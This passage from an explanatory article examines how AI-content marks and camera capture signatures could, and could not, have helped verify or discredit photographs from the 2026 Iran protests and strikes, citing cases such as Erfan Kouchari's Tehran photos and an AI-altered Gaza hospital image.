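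An AI mark could have exposed the fake sooner, perhaps before many people had shared it in good faith. But exposing the fake also gave the deniers their argument. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS described the same problem to PolitiFact after Iranian state media used AI images to illustrate real deaths in a bombing. Identifying those images as AI-generated gave "ammunition" to people who denied that the bombing had happened. AI marking can help people reject a fake picture, but it can't show them that a real one is authentic.

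A capture signature on the real photograph would have rebutted the claim that AI made it, and a signed time would have helped rebut the claim that footage was old. Neither would have established who killed the people in the bags. The internet blackout would also have made the time evidence less precise, since even Apple's later design can show only that a picture was taken at some point while the phone was offline.

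Danger was the greater obstacle. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. In Shiraz, people photographed pools of blood with only the ground in the frame, because raising the phone higher might have attracted attention. A signature could show that a camera took such a picture, but almost nothing in the picture connects it to a place or an event. A witness who has to delete the original after sending a copy through a messaging app may also lose the signature.

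Journalists verified the morgue images without relying on capture signatures. France 24 compared the photograph with several authenticated videos, some filmed in the same courtyard. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026) verified three more videos, whose captions dated the filming to 10 January. Vahid Online, an activist who collects protest footage, published them on 14 January. Several independent recordings of one place are hard to fake consistently, and they can show more of an event than one signed picture. A signature would be most valuable when only one person recorded the event.

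### An original that didn't settle the argument

A second case, from the war that followed, suggests how people might respond to a signed original. On 1 March 2026 the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran for a news outlet linked to the Iranian state. International newspapers published the pictures. An X user then posted coloured "heatmaps" of them, along with output from Gemini and ChatGPT, and claimed the photographs were very likely AI-generated.

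Experts who examined the heatmaps for anlen and Alimardani said they didn't look like the output of real forensic tools, and one thought AI had made them. Kouchari responded by posting his original and edited pictures side by side. The people were in the same positions in both, but the edited versions were much more heavily processed. He wrote that he didn't expect even the raw files to convince his accusers, and he later deleted the post, which had received 615 likes.

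Apple's Reference Image allows a similar comparison, but other people can verify the original. That would have answered one reasonable objection, that anyone can call a file "Original". It might have helped an undecided editor or reader, but it would probably have done less for people who distrusted the pictures because of the outlet's link to the state. A second photographer had recorded the same scene from another position seconds later, and that evidence didn't stop the accusation from spreading.

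If Kouchari's editing software had put an accurate AI mark on his enhanced pictures, the mark could have made his position worse. A similar case involved a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. According to Alimardani and Rigot, unknown people used AI to give him a third leg in April 2024, and others then circulated the altered picture as evidence that images of Palestinian victims were AI-made. An AI mark on the altered picture would have been accurate, but it would have seemed to support that false conclusion. Viewers needed the original photograph to refute it. The investigator Tal Hagin found the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

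Anlen and Alimardani suggest that photo agencies could begin by requiring basic credentials. This is realistic because agencies employ or contract with known photographers and can tell them which equipment to use. Newspapers could then check a disputed picture within minutes. People on social media would benefit only if the credential, or a clear report of it, reached them as quickly as the accusation of fakery. On 9 March an X account used a meaningless analysis of a screenshot to claim that a New York Times photograph from Tehran was fabricated, and its thread received more than 600,000 views. The newspaper publicly rejected the analysis, but anlen and Alimardani say that many Iranians abroad had already accepted the claim.
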